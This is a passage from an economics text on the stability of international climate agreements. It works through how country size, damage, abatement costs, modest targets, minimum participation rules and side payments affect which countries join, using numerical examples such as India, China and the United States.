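Emissions don't quite fit this picture, because countries contribute by limiting their own pollution, not by paying into a common pot. Vicary (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a public good in an international commons*, finds that larger countries still do more in that setting, but that it differs in important ways. One difference is that no country could supply the world's abatement alone, because it can cut only its own emissions. In Shrestha and Feehan's model, by contrast, a country much larger than the rest is the only contributor.

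Schmidt and colleagues find that countries with more people abate more per head, and they liken this to the country-size effects in this literature, which includes Boadway and Hayashi's *Country size and the voluntary provision of international public goods* (1999). But a country that abates a lot on its own does not always gain by joining an agreement, and when costs differ between countries, those that abate a lot alone can be entirely different from those that gain by joining.

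### Adding damage and cost to the condition

Suppose that each unit of abatement is worth v times as much to a person in the country deciding whether to join as to a person in the other member countries, and that abating costs that person k times as much. A person in the deciding country then gets

u = vA − ka²/2

v measures the country's stake in abatement, and k measures its cost of abatement. Both are 1 in the other member countries. The stake is how much the government values abatement, which need not depend on physical damage. Germany's climate policy was more ambitious than that of the richer United States, which Buchholz and Sandler attribute partly to the strength of Germany's Green Party.

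If the country stays out, one more unit of effort per head produces P units of abatement, each worth v to each inhabitant, and costs each inhabitant ka, so the country chooses a target of vP/k. If it joins, one more unit of abatement is worth 1 to each of the R people in the other member countries and v to each of the newcomer's P people, or R + vP in all. The coalition raises abatement in each country until the next unit costs that much. The existing members' target rises from R to R + vP, and the newcomer's rises from vP/k to (R + vP)/k. Members no longer have equal targets per head, because the coalition reaches a given total at the lowest cost when people who can abate more cheaply do more.

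An inhabitant of the newcomer gains because each of the R people in the other countries does vP more, and each unit is worth v. The gain is v²RP. The inhabitant loses because the country's own target rises by R/k beyond the point where cuts pay for themselves. As in the basic model, the shortfall on these extra units averages R/2, so the loss is R²/(2k). Joining therefore changes the payoff by

v²RP − R²/(2k)

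which is zero or more if

2kv²P ≥ R

This is the participation condition when v and k equal 1. The stake enters twice because a high-damage country gets a larger response from the other members and values each unit of it more. High costs make joining more attractive because the coalition then demands less.

The general condition that Finus and McGinty derive also covers the case in which every country has its own v and k. A country's share of the world's benefit is then proportional to vP, and the slope of its costs to k/P. With sums over the other members, country i does not gain by leaving if

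2k_i v_i² P_i ≥ (Σ v_j P_j)² / Σ(P_j / k_j)

The left side without the 2, kv²P, works as a country's adjusted size. In an agreement between two countries, the right side is the other country's adjusted size, so the agreement is stable if neither adjusted size is more than twice the other. A country's adjusted size rises with its abatement cost k, but the effort it makes on its own, vP/k per head, falls. A country with cheap abatement therefore does more alone and is less willing to join.

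### National income as a special case

Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, measures a country's size by its share of world output. He assumes that damage is the same fraction of output everywhere, that countries emit the same amount per dollar of output, and that cutting emissions by a given percentage costs every country the same share of its output. A country acting alone then sets a carbon price equal to its output share times the global social cost of carbon, which is the damage one more ton does worldwide.

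If a country's income per head is y times that of the others, its people lose y times as much from climate damage, so v = y. They also emit y times as much, so a ton is a smaller fraction of their emissions and the next ton is cheaper to cut, which gives k = 1/y. The adjusted size kv²P is then yP, the country's total income, which takes the place of population in the model. A country of 30 million people with twice the others' income per head makes the same choice as a country of 60 million with the same income per head as the others.

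When size is measured by output, the natural pair is the United States and China, whose economy is well over half as large as the American one at market exchange rates. India's economy is far too small for it to be part of the pair. Nordhaus finds that unequal countries pair off by size, the largest with the second-largest and so on down, and suggests that the 2014 climate agreement between China and the United States might be an example. He lets several agreements exist at once, so ten identical countries would form five pairs, whereas the model of Schmidt and colleagues allows only one agreement. Nordhaus calculates that countries acting alone would reach about 12 per cent of the cooperative level of abatement if size is measured by output, compared with about 7 per cent if it is measured by population. The figure for output is higher because output is concentrated in fewer countries than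 people are.

Income matters here only because the model values damage in money, so a poor person's loss counts for less. If a coalition instead gave twice the weight to a dollar gained or lost by people in a poor member country, both v and k for that country would double in the formula, and its adjusted size would be multiplied by eight. The other members would do more on its behalf, and it would have to do less itself. The assumption about whose welfare the coalition adds up, and in what units, can therefore matter more than population.

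### Vulnerable islands and cheap abaters

Each country in the table considers joining a single country with a population of 100 and ordinary damage and costs. Gains and losses are per inhabitant of the joining country.

| Joining country | Its own target | The other's target | Gain from the other's effort | Loss from its own target | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people, ordinary damage and cost | 10 → 110 | 100 → 110 | 1,000 | 5,000 | −4,000 |
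| 1 person, 8 times the damage | 8 → 108 | 100 → 108 | 6,400 | 5,000 | +1,400 |
| 60 people, costs a fifth lower | 75 → 200 | 100 → 160 | 6,000 | 6,250 | −250 |
| 10 people, 10 times the cost | 1 → 11 | 100 → 110 | 1,000 | 500 | +500 |
| 30 people, twice the income | 120 → 320 | 100 → 160 | 12,000 | 10,000 | +2,000 |

The second row describes a vulnerable island state with a hundredth of the other member's population. If costs are equal, the island gains by joining when 2v² is at least 100, which means its damage per head must be at least about seven times the other member's. If it is eight times, the larger country abates 800 tons more on the island's behalf, and the island abates 100 tons more.

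The island's damage can also be too high for an agreement. The larger country gains 100 per head from the island's extra effort regardless of the island's damage, but its loss from raising its own target grows with the square of that damage. If the island's damage per head were 15 times the larger country's, that loss would be 112.5 and the larger country would leave. This pair is stable only if the island's damage per head is between about 7 and 14 times the larger country's.

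Some small states have far less than a hundredth of the other members' population. The Maldives has roughly half a million people, against 2,890 million in India and China together. To gain by joining those two, it would need a damage per head about 54 times theirs. If climate change cost each Indian and Chinese person 2 per cent of their income, a Maldivian with the same income would have to lose more than they earn. The smallest states would therefore gain only if they counted something like the survival of their territory, which a government might value at more than its people's income. The gain also depends on large members following the joint-welfare rule and raising their own targets by 8 per cent when a new member adds 1 per cent more people.

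A country with low abatement costs is the opposite case. A country of 60 with ordinary costs gains 1,000 per head by joining. If its costs are a fifth lower, it loses 250 per head, because each inhabitant must now cut 200 units instead of 160, while the other member cuts no more than before. A country that discovers a less costly way to cut emissions and does not share it could lose its reason to cooperate. If the discovery spread and lowered costs everywhere by the same proportion, the condition would not change.

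The country with ten times the usual cost joins even though it has only 10 people, because membership requires very little of it. Its own people add 100 tons and the other member adds 1,000.

Buchholz and Sandler report that the Oslo Protocol on sulphur emissions required larger percentage cuts from countries that were more productive at making them. Those countries accepted the terms, but this may not contradict the model, because Buchholz and Sandler also treat such agreements as a record of cuts that countries would have made voluntarily. If so, the protocol required little of countries with low abatement costs beyond what already suited them, and it doesn't test whether they would accept a common target set for everyone's benefit.

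### Why most differences shrink an agreement

An agreement of three identical countries is only just stable, so small differences can break it. Finus and McGinty show that when countries differ in either the benefits or the costs of abatement, but not both, a stable agreement has fewer than three members unless three countries happen to be identical. Even then, an outsider would join and destabilize the agreement if its benefit were at least 1.22 times that of each member, or its cost slope at least 1.5 times theirs.

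The same limit applies when members with high benefits also have steep cost slopes. A member with a shallower cost slope than the others does more of the work, and if it also benefits less than they do, it leaves.

That leaves the case where countries with high benefits also have shallow costs. Finus and McGinty find that agreements can grow only with this combination, which they describe as a negative covariance between benefits and costs. But the combination isn't sufficient, because differences in population alone produce it, and a stable agreement among countries that differ only in population has at most two members. A larger country gets a larger share of the world's benefit and can spread a given cut over more people.

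Under the general condition, an agreement of more than three countries also needs members that differ in the product of damage and cost per head, v times k. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the right side of the condition is never larger than the sum of the other members' adjusted sizes, and it equals that sum when the product is the same in all of them. If the product is the same in every country, each member needs at least a third of the coalition's total adjusted size, so the coalition is again limited to two or three members. This is the case in both the population model and Nordhaus's, where v is y and k is 1/y.

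This can even allow a third member with an unequal population. Suppose that people in the United States valued abatement 2.1 times as much as people in India and China, and had the same costs. The United States would then gain by joining the other two, and neither would leave. But below about 2.0 times, the United States would stay out, and above about 2.3 times, China would leave.

### Large agreements without payments

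Finus and McGinty construct an example of a ten-country world in which all countries cooperate without paying each other. Two countries receive 43 and 41 per cent of the global benefit from abatement and have very shallow cost slopes. The other eight receive 2 per cent each, and their cost slopes are more than a thousand times as steep. If costs per head were the same everywhere, these eight would be like tiny islands, each with about 1/1,250 of the largest country's population and 58 times its damage per head.

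This agreement raises total abatement to 2.38 times what the countries would do separately, and their total payoff to 1.51 times. This large improvement contradicts the view that big agreements achieve little, but the two large countries do more than 99 per cent of the abatement. Cooperation between those two alone would double the world's abatement. Almost all of the remaining increase comes from the two large countries abating more to benefit the people of the eight small members. The small members join because the agreement requires almost nothing of them.

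The example is also fragile, because the largest country would leave if its costs were about 5 per cent lower. Finus and McGinty acknowledge that without payments between members, an agreement is stable only if benefits and costs are very skewed. They find that such payments make large agreements possible in many more cases.

Pavlova and de Zeeuw (2012), in *Asymmetries in international environmental agreements*, had already found large stable agreements without payments, but drew a more pessimistic conclusion. Their large agreements depend on including countries with high marginal benefits and low environmental damage. This pairing looks like the reverse of Finus and McGinty's because the two papers define "benefits" differently. In Pavlova and de Zeeuw's model, benefits are what a country gains from emitting, so a country with high benefits finds abatement expensive. In both papers, then,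 the countries that fill out a large agreement gain little from abatement and find it costly.

The papers differ in how much the agreement achieves. Pavlova and de Zeeuw find that such countries contribute hardly anything, so without payments a small agreement of "countries that matter" is always better than a large one of countries that don't. Finus and McGinty attribute this to Pavlova and de Zeeuw allowing only two types of country, which limits how different countries can be. Their own example achieves more because it adds the eight countries to a pair that was already making nearly all the effort, so it does not show that small countries can be brought to make a large effort themselves.

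### Which way real countries differ

Finus and McGinty argue that, for climate change, most industrialised countries have steep abatement cost curves and place a high value on cutting emissions, while most developing countries have shallow cost curves and see the problem as less important. If so, a stable agreement without payments would have fewer than three members.

The evidence on costs is mixed. Finus and McGinty count China and the United States as cheap abaters because they burn a lot of coal, unlike Norway and France. Buchholz and Sandler count China, India and Poland as expensive abaters because their domestic coal is so cheap that giving it up costs a lot. Both can be true, since a country may have many tons of emissions that are easy to cut and still lose a cheap source of power by cutting them. The fall in the price of solar and wind power since both papers appeared favours Finus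 and McGinty's view. Which view is right matters for the model because it determines whether China's costs make it more or less willing to join an agreement.

The forecast that India and China would cooperate holds even if the population figures are far off, but much smaller differences in damage would overturn it. With equal costs, China would leave if its people valued abatement less than about 72 per cent as much as Indians do, and India would leave if that figure were above about 145 per cent. With equal damage, China would leave if its costs were less than about 52 per cent of India's. China's income per head is several times India's, so India would leave if damage and costs follow income, as Nordhaus assumes.

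## How targets are set and what happens when a party leaves

The participation condition also assumes that members follow the joint-welfare rule, so each cuts as much as the whole group would want, and that if one leaves, the rest carry on with a lower target. Many real treaties require much smaller cuts than this rule would, and governments sometimes make a treaty conditional on who joins. Changing either assumption can lead small countries to join.

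### Counting part of the harm to other members

Suppose each member counts the full benefit of its cuts to its own people but only a fraction, d, of the benefit to people in the other member countries. A member with P people then sets a target per head of P + dR, where R is the combined population of the other members. Setting d to 1 gives the joint-welfare rule. If d is 0, every country acts as if there were no treaty.

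A country that joins now raises its target by dR instead of R. The shortfall on these extra units grows from zero to dR, so the loss per inhabitant is d²R²/2. In return, each of the R people in the other member countries does dP more, which is worth dRP to each of the newcomer's inhabitants. Joining therefore changes the payoff by dRP − d²R²/2, which is zero or more if

2P ≥ dR

Halving d halves a country's gain from the others' extra effort but cuts the loss from its own to a quarter. The country of 10 that lost 4,000 per head by joining a country of 100 breaks even when d is 0.2. Its target then rises from 10 to 30 and its partner's from 100 to 102, so each inhabitant of the smaller country gains 200 and loses 200.

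Because dR cannot exceed 2P, a stable agreement also cannot set any member's target above three times what that member would set alone. More modest targets let more countries reach this limit but don't raise it. If all countries are identical, each with a population of one, R is k − 1 in an agreement of k members, so up to 1 + 2/d countries can join.

| Share of others' benefit counted (d) | Largest stable agreement | Member's target | Abatement added | Gain per member |
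|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 3 | 10 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 11 | 3 | 22 | 18 |
| 0.1 | 21 | 3 | 42 | 38 |

Eleven countries that each count a fifth of the others' benefit add 22 units of abatement to what they would do separately, while three that cooperate fully add 6. In a world of 195 identical countries, all could join if each counted about 1 per cent of the others' benefit (d of about 0.01). Abatement would triple, and the agreement would achieve about 2 per cent of the possible gain from cooperation, compared with 0.03 per cent for an agreement of three.

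Finus and Maus (2008) argue in *Modesty May Pay!* that modest targets can explain why some treaties have more members and achieve more than the standard model predicts. In an earlier version of the argument, *Modesty Pays*, Finus (2004) scales down all the harm that members count, including harm to their own people. When members count 65 per cent of that harm, five identical countries can form a stable agreement instead of three. In the units used here, they add 11.25 units of abatement, and each does better than an outsider did under the agreement of three, so outsiders have a reason to accept the new terms. Finus proves that if an ambitious agreement already exists, outsiders join a more modest one only if global emissions fall, and that every country then gains.

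This result for identical countries can reverse when populations differ. Each pair of members adds 2d times the product of their populations to world abatement, so lowering d reduces abatement most when the members are large. With populations in millions, India and China add about 4.2 million units if they cooperate fully. To bring in the United States, d would have to fall to 0.24, and the three countries together would add only 1.5 million. Adding Indonesia as well would lower d to 0.18 and the total to 1.4 million. Any agreement that applies the same d to everyone has to set it low enough for its smallest member, which reduces how much the largest members abate.

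Lowering only the small member's target would be a smaller concession. In the example with the country of 100, the country of 10 would join at a target of 54 if the larger country still raised its own target to 110. Each inhabitant of the larger country would then be 390 better off than if the small country stayed out.

### Uniform percentage cuts

Several treaties have set the same percentage cut for every member. According to Finus, the Helsinki Protocol suggested that countries cut sulphur emissions by 30 per cent from 1980 levels by 1993, and a 1991 protocol required the same percentage cut in volatile organic compounds, from 1988 levels, by 1999. If countries differ only in population and emit the same amount per head, this rule gives them the same target per head, as the joint-welfare rule does. Uniform cuts are wasteful when the cost of cutting emissions differs between countries.

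In *International Environment Conventions* (1992), Hoel studies which countries would join a treaty of this kind. The hundred countries in his example have the same costs, but the damage they suffer ranges from zero to a maximum. The member with the median damage chooses the size of the cut. If countries join whenever they would be better off than with no agreement, 67 of them join and cut their emissions by 45 per cent. World emissions fall by 30 per cent, and the agreement achieves about two-thirds of the gain from full cooperation.

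Hoel then assumes that the others would keep the agreement going if a country left, and the agreement shrinks to two members. They reduce their emissions from 99 to 98 per cent of the unrestrained level. The rule for setting the cut is the same in both calculations, and in this example the median member's choice also maximises the members' total welfare. The drop from 67 members to two therefore comes entirely from what countries expect to happen if they leave.

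### Self-set pledges under the Paris Agreement

The Kyoto Protocol set binding targets through central negotiation. It committed 37 countries to an average cut of 5 per cent, as Harstad (2023) describes in *International Climate Action*. The Paris Agreement of 2015 instead requires each party to prepare and communicate its own "nationally determined contributions".

A government that writes its own pledge can choose any d, including zero. When d is zero, the condition 2P ≥ dR holds for every country, however small, because membership costs nothing. The Paris Agreement's near-universal membership is therefore no evidence that any country does more than it would alone. The agreement requires each party to submit a new, more ambitious pledge every five years, which might push d above zero. However, a party that pledges little faces criticism but no penalty. How the ambition of pledges varies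 with country size is an empirical question.

Economists disagree about whether this design is an improvement. Christian Gollier and Jean Tirole called the strategy "completely inadequate", as quoted in Harstad's slides for *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining*. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad 2024) contrasts "deep-but-narrow" agreements with "broad-but-shallow" ones and shows that shallow agreements can attract more members. Which does better in the population model depends on who would join a deep agreement. If India and China would cooperate fully, weakening the terms to bring in others loses more than it gains. If no large country would accept a deep agreement, a shallow one is better than none. Harstad points out that Kyoto and Paris provide only two observations, which are too few to settle the question.

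### If one exit ends the agreement

Now return to the joint-welfare rule and suppose that when any member leaves, the agreement collapses and every country acts alone. Let S be the combined population of all the members, including the country that is thinking of leaving. Leaving aside outsiders' abatement, each inhabitant gets S²/2 if the country stays. If it leaves, every member reverts to a target equal to its own population, so each inhabitant gets the sum of all the members' squared populations, minus P²/2. Dividing everything by S² shows that the country stays if

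½ + x²/2 ≥ the sum of all members' squared shares

where x is the country's own share of the members' total population. The sum of squared shares measures how concentrated the membership is. It is close to 1 when one member has nearly all the people, and low when many members are of similar size. If it is no more than one half, every member stays, however small.

The table gives the payoff per head of a country of 10 that belongs to an agreement with 100 other people.

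| Other members | Stays | Leaves, others carry on | Leaves, agreement collapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One country of 100 | 6,050 | 10,050 | 10,050 |
| Two countries of 50 | 6,050 | 10,050 | 5,050 |
| Ten countries of 10 | 6,050 | 10,050 | 1,050 |

The small country leaves an agreement with a single partner of size 100, because that partner would do nearly as much alone. It stays in an agreement with two countries of size 50, because if it left, they would stop cooperating with each other and do half as much per head. The small country gains far more from their cooperation with each other than from the extra effort they make on its behalf.

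This belief changes the forecast for real populations. The United States is far too small to gain by joining India and China if those two would carry on without it. If their agreement would collapse without the new member, any country with more than about 0.7 million people would gain by joining. An agreement of every country in the world would also be stable, since the sum of squared population shares would be less than a tenth. No group of countries could gain by leaving together if the rest then split up, because no country has more than half the world's people.

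As Grabisch and colleagues describe it, Parkash Chander and Henry Tulkens based their case for a worldwide agreement on the belief that any departure makes the whole agreement fall apart, so no country wants to leave. Chander and Tulkens work with countries that differ in more than population, so they also need a way of sharing the gains.

### Whether the threat is credible

After the country of 10 leaves, each inhabitant of the two countries of 50 gets 5,100 if those two continue the agreement and 3,850 if they dissolve it, down from 6,050 before. Dissolving it would more than double their loss and gain them nothing, because the small country would already have left. A government that expected them to act in their own interest would not believe their threat to dissolve it.

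When a small member leaves, the remaining members become more willing to stay, because each now has a larger share of the coalition's population.

The threat that an agreement will collapse if a member leaves is credible if the remaining members would no longer gain by abating, as in Kolstad's model. Hong and Karp (2012), in *International Environmental Agreements with Mixed Strategies and Investment*, give an example in which a unit of abatement gives every country a benefit of 1 and costs the abating country 3.2. Four members gain by abating, since each gets 4 − 3.2 = 0.8, but three would not. A fifth member would leave, because the other four would abate without it. The threat therefore works only when every member is indispensable, and a small country is rarely indispensable to an agreement with large ones.

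Real exits also suggest that agreements survive when a party leaves. Grabisch and colleagues note that Canada left the Kyoto Protocol and the United States left the Paris Agreement. Neither exit ended the treaty involved, although the United States is one of the largest emitters. The Paris case is weak evidence, however, because its members set their own pledges and so have little cooperation to withdraw.

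### Looking several exits ahead

Effrosyni Diamantoudi and Eftichios Sartzetakis argue that a country thinking of leaving should ask which other members would follow and what agreement would remain at the end. Economists call an agreement *farsightedly stable* if it remains stable when countries reason this way. Grabisch and colleagues describe this approach as a middle way between optimism that the coalition will stay intact and fear that it will disintegrate.

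In an example with ten identical countries, each with a population of one, five have formed an agreement and get 17.5 each. A member that left would get 21.5 if the other four kept the agreement, but they would not, because each would get 14 and could get 15.5 by leaving the other three in the agreement. The first country to leave would therefore end up with 15.5, so it stays. An agreement of eight is also stable, because one exit would lead to others until five members remained. An agreement of all ten is not stable, because if one country left, only one more would follow. Eight members would remain, and the first country to leave would get 65.5 instead of 50.

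Farsightedness thus makes larger agreements possible among countries of equal size, but it does little to keep a small country in an agreement with large ones. If the country of 10 leaves two countries of 50, neither large country wants to leave next, because each has half the people in the remaining pair. A farsighted government in the small country would therefore leave, just as a short-sighted one would.

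### Agreements that countries can renegotiate

Governments meet repeatedly, so a country that free-rides now may face punishment later. Harstad describes the harshest punishment, in which every country returns to business as usual after a single violation. This threat can sustain full cooperation if governments put enough weight on the future. He considers it harder in one respect to keep members to their promises than to get them to join, because a member that breaks its promise benefits from the others' full effort until they notice.

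In the example of one country of 10 and two of 50, the small country would get 11,050 per head if it broke the agreement while the others still kept to a target of 110, and 5,050 in every later period. If it complied, it would get 6,050 in every period. It therefore complies only if its government values a payoff one period later at 83 per cent or more of the same payoff now, so it has to be far more patient than the countries of 50, for which the figure is 45 per cent. The punishment also has the same weakness as before, since the large countries would prefer to go on cooperating with each other.

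Kováč and Schmidt (2019), in *A simple dynamic climate cooperation model*, propose delay as a more credible punishment. In their model, countries that do not sign a long-term treaty now can negotiate again in the next period. Members who expect a larger agreement next time refuse to commit to a small one. A single refusal therefore delays the treaty instead of leaving a slightly smaller one in place, and large agreements can be stable if governments are patient. If countries could sign short-term agreements in the meantime without delay, the model would give the same result as a single round of talks.

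Their countries are identical, but the same reasoning shows how much a small country matters to its partners. The two countries of 50 can sign without the country of 10 and get 5,100 in every period, or they can wait, get 3,850 for one period, and get 6,050 from then on if the small country signs. Waiting is better for them if they value next period's payoff at 57 per cent or more of this period's. With a country of 1 in place of the country of 10, the threshold is 93 per cent. If negotiating rounds were five years apart and governments discounted the future at 5 per cent a year, they would value next period's payoff at about 78 per cent of this period's, so they would wait for the country of 10 but not for the country of 1.

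Waiting also makes sense for the large countries only if they expect the small one to sign next time. If they expect another refusal, they sign without it, and the small country gets 10,050 per head as an outsider. A small country therefore gains from a reputation for refusing. Kováč and Schmidt make the related point that no country has a reason to build a reputation for being more cooperative than others.

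The length of an agreement can also discourage countries from staying out. Harstad explains that countries invest less in clean technology before renegotiating, because those that have invested more end up with lower emission allowances. This makes short-term agreements costly. If too few countries join, members may still prefer a short-term agreement in the hope that more will join later, which makes staying out less attractive. Kováč and Schmidt warn that such results are sensitive to small details of how the negotiations work.

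### Minimum participation rules

A treaty can include the threat of collapse in its text through a minimum participation rule, under which it takes effect only once enough countries, or countries with enough emissions, have joined. Suppose the treaty between the two countries of 50 and the country of 10 requires its members to have 110 people in total. If the small country refuses, nobody cooperates and it gets 5,050 per head instead of 6,050, so it joins. If the threshold is 100, the two larger countries can meet it alone, so the small country stays out and gets 10,050 per head. Under either threshold, the treaty cannot take effect without both larger countries.

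The larger countries would choose the threshold of 110 because it brings each of their inhabitants 6,050 instead of 5,100. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties* (2009) gives a similar explanation of why countries that are tempted to free-ride still agree to bind themselves. In its model, countries set the minimum participation themselves, and some but not all of them join the resulting agreement.

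Like other threats, the rule is weak because members may gain by not carrying it out. If only the two countries of 50 ratify, both would gain by dropping the rule and signing a new treaty without the small country. Hong and Karp observe that a minimum chosen in advance may commit members to act against their own interest later. The cost and delay of drafting a new treaty strengthen the commitment, but a large group is still unlikely to abandon a treaty because one small country refused to join.

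The Kyoto Protocol required ratification by 55 parties, including industrialised countries that had produced at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States had produced 36.1 per cent and did not ratify. This left 63.9 per cent, so any remaining country with a share above 8.9 per cent could block the treaty by refusing to ratify. Russia had 17.4 per cent, and the protocol entered into force in February 2005, ninety days after Russia ratified. Japan, with 8.5 per cent, was just too small to block the treaty alone, and Luxembourg, with 0.1 per cent, was far too small.

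The Paris Agreement could take effect only after at least 55 parties, accounting for at least 55 per cent of global greenhouse gas emissions, had joined. The UN's list put China's share at about 20 per cent and the United States' at about 18 per cent, so neither could block the treaty alone, although together they could have made the threshold much harder to reach. Small countries counted towards the 55 parties, but no single one was needed. Emission thresholds therefore put pressure on the countries that already have the strongest reason to cooperate. A rule that put pressure on small countries would have to require all of them to join, and then each could hold up the treaty to demand better terms.

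These rules also apply only to the start of a treaty. Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty does not end merely because its membership falls below the number it needed to take effect, unless its text says otherwise. A country that joins to bring a treaty into force can usually leave later without ending it.

### When outsiders cut back

So far each unit of abatement has been worth the same, so outsiders do not react to what members do. If benefits are concave, meaning each further unit is worth less than the one before, outsiders abate less when members abate more.

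Suppose outsiders cancel a fraction s of every extra ton. When a country of P joins members with R people, the agreement adds 2RP tons, of which (1 − s) × 2RP remain. The newcomer's costs rise by RP + R²/2 per head, as before. The condition for joining is then approximately

2(1 − 2s)P ≥ R

To gain by joining, a newcomer needs half as many people as the other members combined, if outsiders do most of the world's abatement and one country's joining therefore hardly changes the value of a further ton. If outsiders cancel a tenth of each extra ton, the newcomer needs 63 per cent as many people as the other members. If they cancel a quarter, it needs as many as all the others combined, and if they cancel half or more, no country gains by joining. China would leave an agreement with India once outsiders cancelled about 24 per cent.

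Modest targets still help in this setting, because R becomes dR in the condition. Finus expects modest targets to help more when benefits are concave, since outsiders then do more when members do less.

Grüning and Peters (2010), in *Can Justice and Fairness Enlarge International Environmental Agreements?*, model an extreme case in which benefits rise with the logarithm of total abatement, each unit costs the same, and countries are identical. If countries care only about themselves, outsiders stop abating once an agreement forms, and no agreement is stable with four or more countries. Grüning and Peters then assume that governments also dislike large differences in how much countries abate. Outsiders then do more and members do less, so leaving saves less and larger agreements become stable. This dislike does not help medium-sized agreements, where members and outsiders differ most.

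The size of an agreement can also change over time if damage accelerates as the planet warms. In the basic model, the severity of climate damage does not affect who joins. *Two Margins of Climate Cooperation* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2026) simulates a world in which damage rises ever faster with temperature and regions can join or leave at any time. As the temperature rises, the gap between members' and outsiders' emissions widens, so staying out becomes more attractive and the stable agreement shrinks. Advanced economies remain members, while emerging and developing regions enter and leave.

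Whether outsiders really cut back is less clear. *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking* (Melnick, 2025) finds that countries' climate actions tend to rise together over time. Melnick attributes this to governments learning from others' efforts whether a green transition is worthwhile. If each extra ton of abatement by members led outsiders to abate another tenth of a ton, s would be −0.1, and a newcomer would need only 42 per cent as many people as the other members. But countries might also act together because solar and wind power are getting cheaper for all of them, in which case one country's decision to join would have no such effect on the others.

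## Payments that bring small parties in

A payment can make joining an agreement worthwhile for a small country. When the country of 10 joins a single country of 100, its people lose 40,000 in total and the larger country's people gain 95,000, so the two countries together gain 55,000. If the larger country pays the smaller one 60,000 on condition that it joins, the small country is 20,000 better off than it would be outside, and the larger one is 35,000 better off. Any payment between 40,000 and 95,000 leaves both better off.

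Economists call such a payment a transfer. It moves some of the members' total welfare from one country to another without changing anyone's abatement.

### Every member has a price

Two countries can always make this bargain, because cooperating always gives them a joint surplus. With more members, the payers may want to leave too. Suppose the hundred people live in ten countries of 10 people each, so that the agreement has eleven equal members. Any one of them would get 100,500 in total by leaving while the other ten carried on, so each must receive at least that much to stay. Together the eleven need 1,105,500, but the agreement produces only 665,500. The ten countries gain 95,000 when the eleventh joins, but only compared with an agreement of ten, which each of them already had a reason to leave.

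Eyckmans and Finus (2009), in *An Almost Ideal Sharing Scheme for Coalition Games with Externalities*, call an agreement *potentially internally stable* if its members' total payoff is at least the sum of their free-rider payoffs. Payments between members can keep everyone in if, and only if, the agreement passes this test. Their sharing rule gives each member its free-rider payoff plus a share of any surplus. The shares can be any non-negative numbers that add up to one, and Eyckmans and Finus prove that the choice of shares doesn't affect which agreements are stable. They also prove that, when outsiders benefit from cooperation, the rule stabilises the agreement with the highest world welfare among those that pass the test.

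In Eyckmans and Finus's four-player example, the players together can earn 17⅔, but their free-rider payoffs add up to 18⅔, so no payments can keep all four in an agreement. Three of them can form a stable agreement under the rule, which brings the world total to 75.5 per cent of the maximum. Eyckmans and Finus also tried older ways of dividing the gains, such as the Shapley value, which pays players according to what they add to the group on average. The best of these reached 45.3 per cent, and two, including the Shapley value, produced no stable agreement.

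Weikard (2009, *Cartel Stability under an Optimal Sharing Rule*) and Matthew McGinty independently arrived at the same kind of rule, and economists have since tested it in the laboratory. In *Asymmetry, optimal transfers and international environmental agreements*, Colmer finds that participation under the rule rises as countries become more different.

The claim that the shares do not matter assumes that governments care only about their own payoffs. *Coalition Formation with Cooperation-Enhancing Transfers When Players Are Heterogeneous and Inequality-Averse* (2025) assumes that they also dislike unequal outcomes, in which case the way members divide the surplus affects who stays. In simulations with twelve players, a payment scheme designed for such governments can keep nine in the agreement, but only at one level of inequality aversion. Much stronger aversion makes agreements smaller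 again.

### The condition in terms of population

In the population model, the test depends only on how the members' people are divided among them. Let S be the members' combined population. Leaving aside outsiders' abatement, which is the same either way, each inhabitant of a member country gets S²/2, so the agreement produces S³/2 in total. If a country with P people leaves, the rest abate (S − P)² and each of its inhabitants gets

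(S − P)² + P²/2

Multiplying by P gives the country's free-rider payoff. Adding these up over all members gives

S³ − 2S × (sum of P²) + 1.5 × (sum of P³)

The agreement has to produce at least this much. Dividing by S³, and writing x for each member's share of the combined population, leaves

2 × (sum of x²) − 1.5 × (sum of x³) ≥ ½

Finus and McGinty derive a general version for countries whose benefits and costs differ in any way. It reduces to this one when the countries differ only in population.

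| Members | Left side of the condition | Can payments hold them together? |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 10 | 0.54 | Yes |
| 50, 50 and 10 | 0.56 | Yes |
| Three equal countries | 0.50 | Only just |
| Four equal countries | 0.41 | No |
| Eleven equal countries | 0.17 | No |
| One country of 77 and 23 countries of 1 | 0.51 | Yes |
| India, China and the United States | 0.55 | Yes |
| India, China, the United States and Indonesia | 0.496 | No |
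| Every country in the world | About 0.1 | No |

Payments work best when a few members have most of the population. If one country has about 77 per cent of the coalition's population, the condition holds however the remaining 23 per cent is divided, even among thousands of tiny states. The exact figure is (1 + √13)/6. Two equally large countries need about 86 per cent between them.

Three equal countries meet the condition exactly, so they have no surplus to pay a small fourth country to join. A large fourth country could join only if it had at least five times the population of each of the others, and it would then make the payments.

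Payments work better among unequal countries because members can save on abatement costs by sharing the work more evenly, a gain that outsiders cannot share. Acting alone, the country of 100 abates 100 per head and the country of 10 abates 10 per head, so the next unit costs ten times as much in the large country. If the two spread the same total evenly, at about 92 per head, they would save 36,800, which is two-thirds of their joint surplus of 55,000. The rest comes from additional abatement, which also benefits outsiders and so does less to persuade them to join. Countries of equal size already abate equally when they act alone, so they have no such saving to divide.

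### Paying the United States to join

Any agreement of three countries can pay every member its free-rider payoff. The surplus left over is half the sum of three terms, each one country's population times the squared difference between the other two populations. This surplus is never negative, and it is zero only when the three populations are equal.

The United States would lose by joining India and China without a payment, but they could pay it enough to join. With populations measured in millions, it would need at least 1.1 billion of the model's units. India could pay up to 1.55 billion and China up to 1.29 billion before either did better by leaving, which leaves 1.7 billion above the minimum payment for the three to divide. The enlarged agreement would raise world abatement from about 13 per cent of the full-cooperation level to about 16 per cent, and would raise the share of the possible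 welfare gain achieved from 10 per cent to about 15 per cent.

The three could add a fourth country only if it had fewer than about 258 million people, which rules out Indonesia, with 288 million. If India and China left the United States out, they could afford to bring in very small countries with a combined population of about 475 million, still far short of a worldwide agreement.

The model unrealistically has India and China paying the United States to cut emissions because it is based on population and leaves out income. If damage and costs follow national income, as Nordhaus assumes, the same condition holds with shares of income in place of shares of population. India is then the small party, and the United States and China pay it.

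### How much the payments buy

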